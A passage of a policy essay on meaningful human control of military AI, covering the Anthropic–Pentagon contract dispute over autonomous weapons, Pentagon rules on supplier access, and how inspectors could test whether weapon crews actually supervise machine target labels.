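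The policy Britain published in 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which may mean either live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. Boardman and McNeish use nearly the same phrase in the title of their paper. The British wording has the flexibility of "appropriate levels" and some of the same vagueness, but it allows for forms of control other than an operator's presence during the attack. A policy that relies on limits set beforehand needs to specify who checks them afterwards.

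Public opinion somewhat favors treaty supporters. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Britain, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But respondents did not reject military AI in general, and the best predictor of support was a belief that AI is beneficial. A rule against machines that kill without human control would therefore probably be more popular than one that also restricted recommendation software.

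### Anthropic and the creator's veto

Treaties bind governments, but a company that makes an AI model can also try to set conditions by contract. Anthropic, whose model Claude runs on the Pentagon's classified networks, wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

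Even if creators have a duty to tell users about a system's limits, people dispute whether they may also enforce those limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the technology is not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that people should make the final decision to use force. Anthropic is well placed to judge its model's reliability, and tests could check its claims. Who should make the final decision is a moral and political question, on which an AI company has no special authority.

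The Pentagon can reply that elected leaders and commanders are responsible for how the country fights, and that they are accountable to the law and the public in a way a supplier is not. The June memorandum adds the practical argument that troops need tools that will still work in the middle of a war. A general ban on "fully autonomous" use could also prohibit defences that protect lives. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes about the lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is, and a contract that used the term would be open to the same disagreement.

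Both arguments have merit, partly because they answer different questions. A use can be lawful even if the machine cannot do it reliably. The crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, was acting within its rules of engagement. So permission for "any lawful use" does not remove anyone's duty to check whether the model works for that use. But a supplier's veto is a crude way to enforce this duty, because the supplier does not know the commander's purpose or what the alternative would be. A more precise contract might list the conditions for which the supplier has test evidence and require written approval from a named official for any use outside them.

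In the dispute, Trump tried to bar federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems. Anthropic then sued, AP reports. A court ruling on whether the government was entitled to take these steps would not show whether the model is fit to control a weapon.

The June memorandum strengthened the government's position. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes it as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is narrower, applying to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies and allowing waivers of up to a year.

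One of those policies bars any company from having the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract term that forbids a use is not obviously such a capability, since it gives the supplier a legal claim rather than a technical means of stopping the system. An official could still argue that a supplier who threatens to withdraw over a forbidden use is preventing use.

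Under this policy, a supplier that discovered a fault like the Patriot clock error could warn the Pentagon and offer a patch, but could not install it unannounced. This is sensible, because a crew's machine should not change unexpectedly during a battle. But it means a correction can be delayed by the need for approval, as well as by the testing and transport that delayed the patch for Dhahran.

### What a supplier could see after delivery

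Anthropic would have had trouble checking the assurances it wanted, because a supplier on a classified network sees only what the customer allows. The Pentagon's September rule on AI-assisted programming suggests how it approaches inspection, though the rule covers coding tools and not targeting. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, suppliers of approved AI services must guarantee that they will not share government data or prompts, and must give the buyer the right to inspect by letting designated authorities audit and monitor use of the services.

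Even complete records of a model's inputs and outputs would not show a supplier whether a promise of human control had been kept, because the promise concerns what happens after the model has finished. If a model labels an object in an image "missile launcher", the record looks the same whether an analyst will study the answer for ten minutes or a weapon will act on it at once. To verify the promise, the supplier would need the unit's own records of how it reviewed each recommendation.

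A supplier can do more before delivery than after. It can test the model for the uses it expects, publish the failures, and build in limits that the customer can inspect. After delivery, it depends on users to report errors, and it may hear of fewer if it is in a lawsuit with the customer.

### What an inspector could test

An inspector visiting the officer's battery could check some of these requirements with a stopwatch and records, but would have to take someone's word for the others. The table lists one way to test each requirement and whether a crew could pass with an operator who was present but not paying attention.

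| Requirement | How an inspector might test it | Could an inattentive operator pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive human control, loose reading | See whether someone is at the console | Yes |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Read the design review, test reports and training records | Yes, unless someone has set a level for the crew |
| A means to intervene or terminate | Operate the control in a trial and time its effect | Yes, because the test is of the control |
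| Records of target-selection data and logic | Try to reconstruct a past engagement from them | Yes, because the machine keeps the records |
| Training to reduce automation bias | Give crews wrong advice and count how often they follow it | Only if the inspector checks attendance instead |
| Ability to monitor and take corrective action | Introduce a fault without warning and see who notices | No |

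The requirements in the middle rows are useful even though they don't test attention. An alert officer can't help if the override is broken, and without records nobody can tell whether an approval was careful or careless. But only an unexpected event shows whether the person is supervising, and few of the rules require one. The Pentagon's 2024 manual for testing AI systems comes closest because it includes measures of whether users recognise unexpected behaviour in time.

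Such a test need not be large. Suppose a force decided that an appropriate level of judgement means catching at least 80 percent of the machine's wrong labels. An inspector could insert one wrong label, unannounced, into each of a series of full-length simulated watches. If crews caught all of them in 14 watches, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that they met the standard, because crews who caught exactly 80 percent would do this only about 4 percent of the time. If they missed one, the inspector would need 22 watches in total. The inspector would also have to count challenges to correct labels, since an officer who objected to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The result would apply only to the kinds of error in the test, but the test would define "appropriate" as a standard that a crew could fail to meet.

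Someone would still have to order the test and read the result. The Pentagon division that helps teach the responsible-AI principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Outsiders see very little of the Pentagon's oversight. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that the department could not comment on the directive's review process for any particular weapon. The defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and to share details of its safety testing, which would at least let legislators ask how many wrong labels a crew had missed.
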